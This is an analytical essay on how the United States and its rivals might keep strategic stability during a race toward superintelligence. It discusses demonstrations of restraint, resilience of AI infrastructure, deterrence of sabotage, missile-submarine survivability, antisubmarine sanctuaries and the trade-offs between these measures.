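If no agreement stops one country from pulling ahead in AI, that country could try to convince its rivals that it will not use its lead to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The usual ways of showing good faith work badly. A large sacrifice proves little, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would also make one to avoid being attacked first. A public promise puts the country's reputation at risk, but a dominant country might no longer need that reputation. A sincere president may also have an aggressive successor.

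Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination, and a country with superintelligence might be able to take it back by force. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that would fire only after an enemy attack, and a mechanism that would cut the power to American military data centres after an American first strike. Both depend on a machine correctly judging who attacked whom, and either side might try to deceive it.

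Some weaker measures would need no new technology. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, including a covert one. AI developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that describe how their models should behave. As with the similar limit that Delaney considered, a rival would want proof, because someone could cheaply undo a model's training or the government could secretly have a second model.

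These measures could prevent an attack without removing all doubt. In the bargaining example, war became the better choice once the chance that the rival would gain decisive power and exploit it passed about 44%. Suppose a government saw a 90% chance that the rival would gain that power and a 60% chance that it would then exploit it. The combined chance would be 54%, and the government would attack. Lowering the 60% estimate to 49% would be just enough to stop it.

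The leader could also give its rival a stake in the leader's success. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, suggests measures such as technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms. Even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing if Chinese leaders expected American allies to restrain the United States. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He also warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals will believe actions over words.

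### Making an attack fail

A government that fears a rival's AI may still hold back if an attack seems unlikely to work. Mueller lists ways to make an attack less likely to work, including active defences, concealment, hardened sites and spare capacity in several places, possibly in allied countries. Companies would have to pay for most of this in advance and accept some loss of efficiency, and an attacker could look for whatever they had left unprotected.

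The test for limited attacks shows roughly how much better defences could help. In the original example, an attack with a 50% chance of success was worth at most a 0.4% risk of war. If better defences cut its chance of success to 25%, the tolerable risk would fall to 0.15%. At 10%, the attack would bring no net gain even with no risk of war. Defences do less against attacks that cost almost nothing to attempt. The cyberattack in that example would stay worthwhile until its chance of success fell below 25%.

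*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making resilience the centre of American policy. The United States would protect its AI industry from disruption and develop ways to counter whatever military capabilities its rivals gained from AI, without needing to win the race or slow it down. Resilience addresses the motive for attack as well as the opportunity, because even a modest guarantee against losing everything made waiting as good as war in the bargaining example. The strategy's weakness is that a sudden leap in a rival's AI could leave too little time to build the countermeasures.

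Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience, formal American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence on the rival's progress, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He offers this as an alternative to MAIM's threats of sabotage. He argues that MAIM would have the opposite effect to mutual assured destruction, to which its supporters compare it. In his view, the Cold War was stable because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first.

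This is a strong objection to MAIM, but Mazarr's own plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment looks like defeat. AI has kept advancing in steps, though quickly. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden leap might still attack, and the pledges alone would not stop them. As he suggests, the pledges would be useful mainly as a basis for further agreements.

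### Threatening to retaliate

Threatening retaliation may look cheaper than protecting every data centre, because the United States and China already pay for large armed forces. According to Mueller, their nuclear and conventional weapons probably do much to deter large attacks on AI infrastructure. Small or deniable attacks are harder to deter. A threat to respond in kind may not be enough, because a country losing the AI race might be willing to sacrifice some of its own AI programme to damage a better one. A government can make its threats more credible by stating exactly what would trigger retaliation, but its rival may then feel safe doing anything just short of that.

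Better methods of tracing attackers would help deter attacks. The cyberattack example assumed a 50% chance that the victim would identify the attacker, which put the risk of war at 0.05%. If identification were certain, the risk would double to 0.1%, the most the attacker was willing to accept. The drawback is that an attack that went ahead anyway would carry this higher risk, though certainty would also prevent the victim from retaliating against the wrong country.

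### Keeping a second strike without perfect hiding places

Making missile submarines quieter is the most direct way to protect them, and decoys, jamming and defended patrol areas can help. A new class of submarine takes many years to build, so a country also needs protection against a sudden improvement in the enemy's sensors. Land-based missiles and bombers provide some of that protection. If an attacker had a 59% chance of destroying all five submarines at sea and an independent 50% chance of destroying every mobile missile, it would have only about a 30% chance of doing both. Britain relies entirely on submarines and would find it expensive to add land-based missiles or bombers.

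Reducing arsenals can increase the risk if it leaves a country with fewer submarines. In 1982 President Reagan proposed limits on warheads that would have cut the American force from as many as 42 missile submarines to 15 or fewer, according to Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. At most ten would have been at sea, compared with 25 to 30 at the time. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each submarine would have a 7% chance of destroying all 25, but a 35% chance of destroying all ten. A treaty could reduce this danger by encouraging countries to put fewer warheads on each submarine instead of keeping fewer submarines.

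A mix of nuclear forces helps less if the same advances in sensing and AI expose all of them. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller expected this to happen to all the major nuclear powers at about the same time, within 20 or 25 years, because each would keep up with the others' technology. She called the result "transparency parity". She wants governments to consider strengthening deterrence, relying more on defences, and negotiating to preserve one another's second-strike capability.

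Gottemoeller sees an argument that equal vulnerability could be stable, since any extra missiles a country built would be exposed too. But she also expects every country to keep its weapons on high alert, so a false alarm could be disastrous. The transition to that state may be even more dangerous, because one country could learn to find its rival's submarines while its own remained hidden. Relying on defences has a similar problem, since a missile shield built to protect a country from a first strike could also protect it from a weakened retaliation after its own first strike. Negotiation therefore looks like the most promising of her options, provided the parties can agree on terms they can check.

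### Agreeing not to hunt missile submarines

Proposals for areas free of antisubmarine warfare date from the Cold War. The Simons Foundation's *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (2018) describes how strategists, peace researchers and some military planners feared that an accident while one submarine trailed another could set off a wider conflict. They proposed sanctuaries where missile submarines could patrol without being trailed, and the Arctic was prominent in their plans. The Soviet Union made similar proposals.

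*Partitioning Nuclear Oceans*, a paper from ACDIS, an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, goes further by proposing two zones for each participating country. Each country would have a special zone near home that the other participants' navies would stay out of. A larger zone around it would be reserved for that country's missile submarines, and other navies could sail there but would accept limits on searching for submarines. China's special zone might be the South China Sea, and the American one the Gulf of Mexico. The Chinese zone would be very hard to negotiate, since several of China's neighbours claim parts of that sea and the US Navy insists on its right to operate there.

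Navies have military reasons to resist sanctuaries for missile submarines. A sanctuary would free the enemy's attack submarines from guarding its missile submarines, so they could hunt ships elsewhere. One purpose of American planning was to keep them on guard duty, according to FAS (1986), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. A sanctuary would also shelter any attack submarines that stayed inside. The bargain would be uneven as well, because American missile submarines already hide in the open ocean and would gain little from a sanctuary of their own. An article published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association that supports the submarine force, called it unfortunate that American participants in talks with Soviet experts had raised the idea of sanctuaries.

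A ban on trailing would be almost impossible to verify in the open ocean. A crew that hears nothing behind its submarine cannot tell whether nobody is there or the follower is very quiet. Successful trailing would also leave outsiders no evidence, though a collision can give them something to debate. After the American attack submarine Baton Rouge collided with a Russian submarine in the Barents Sea, the Russian analyst Eugene Miasnikov argued that the United States might still be able to trail Russian missile submarines. Brooks, an American ambassador who had commanded an attack submarine, discussed that argument in the submariners' journal.

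A ban on attack submarines in a bastion would be easier to check. In the earlier example, the defender's seabed sensors took 30 days on average to find an intruder, which would give them an 86% chance of detecting one that stayed for 60 days. But the defender might not know which country had sent it, and publishing the evidence would reveal how good the sensors were. The ban would also be most likely to break down in a war, when the missile submarines would need it most. It would be most useful in peacetime and early in a crisis, when it could stop the rush of attack submarines into the Barents Sea that Barry Posen feared.

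Governments could start with less ambitious steps. American officials often said that the Soviet Union expected attacks on its missile submarines, but *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) suggests that American statements may have encouraged this expectation. The United States could avoid announcing that it plans to hunt Chinese missile submarines in a conventional war. China could base its missile submarines separately from its attack submarines and give them their own transmitters, so that an American commander would be less likely to threaten them by mistake. Neither step would need inspectors, although Beijing would have no proof that American war plans matched the public statements.

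### When one measure undermines another

Moving AI data centres underground protects them from attack, but a rival may see it as preparation for a breakout, a rapid push for superintelligence that nobody else could stop. Spreading the work over many sites makes inspections harder. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, which works only if the sites stay vulnerable. Keeping chips abroad as a deposit would reassure a rival partly because they would be easier to seize or destroy, but that would also make them a tempting target. Mueller observes that a country cannot maximise both protection and the vulnerability that reassures rivals.

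Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious, but it also makes the rival more capable. Better intelligence could prevent a war over an AI lead that does not exist, but spying can look like preparation for sabotage. Mueller considers better methods of tracing attacks a clear improvement, and finds that many measures to make AI systems more resilient threaten nobody. Backup power and spare network links, for example, would help a data centre recover from sabotage without hiding its activities. They are a sensible place to start, though they would not stop a determined missile attack.

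At sea, how threatening a country's sensors seem to others depends largely on where it puts them and whether they can move. Microphones fixed to the seabed near a country's own missile submarines can expose intruders but cannot follow a foreign submarine across an ocean. A long-range drone could do both, and its owner could change its mission without anyone noticing. Sensors across a strait are also ambiguous if another country's missile submarines have to pass through it. Russia could reasonably see Britain's Atlantic Bastion drones, for example, as a threat to any missile submarine it sent into the Atlantic, even if Britain meant them to protect its own submarines.
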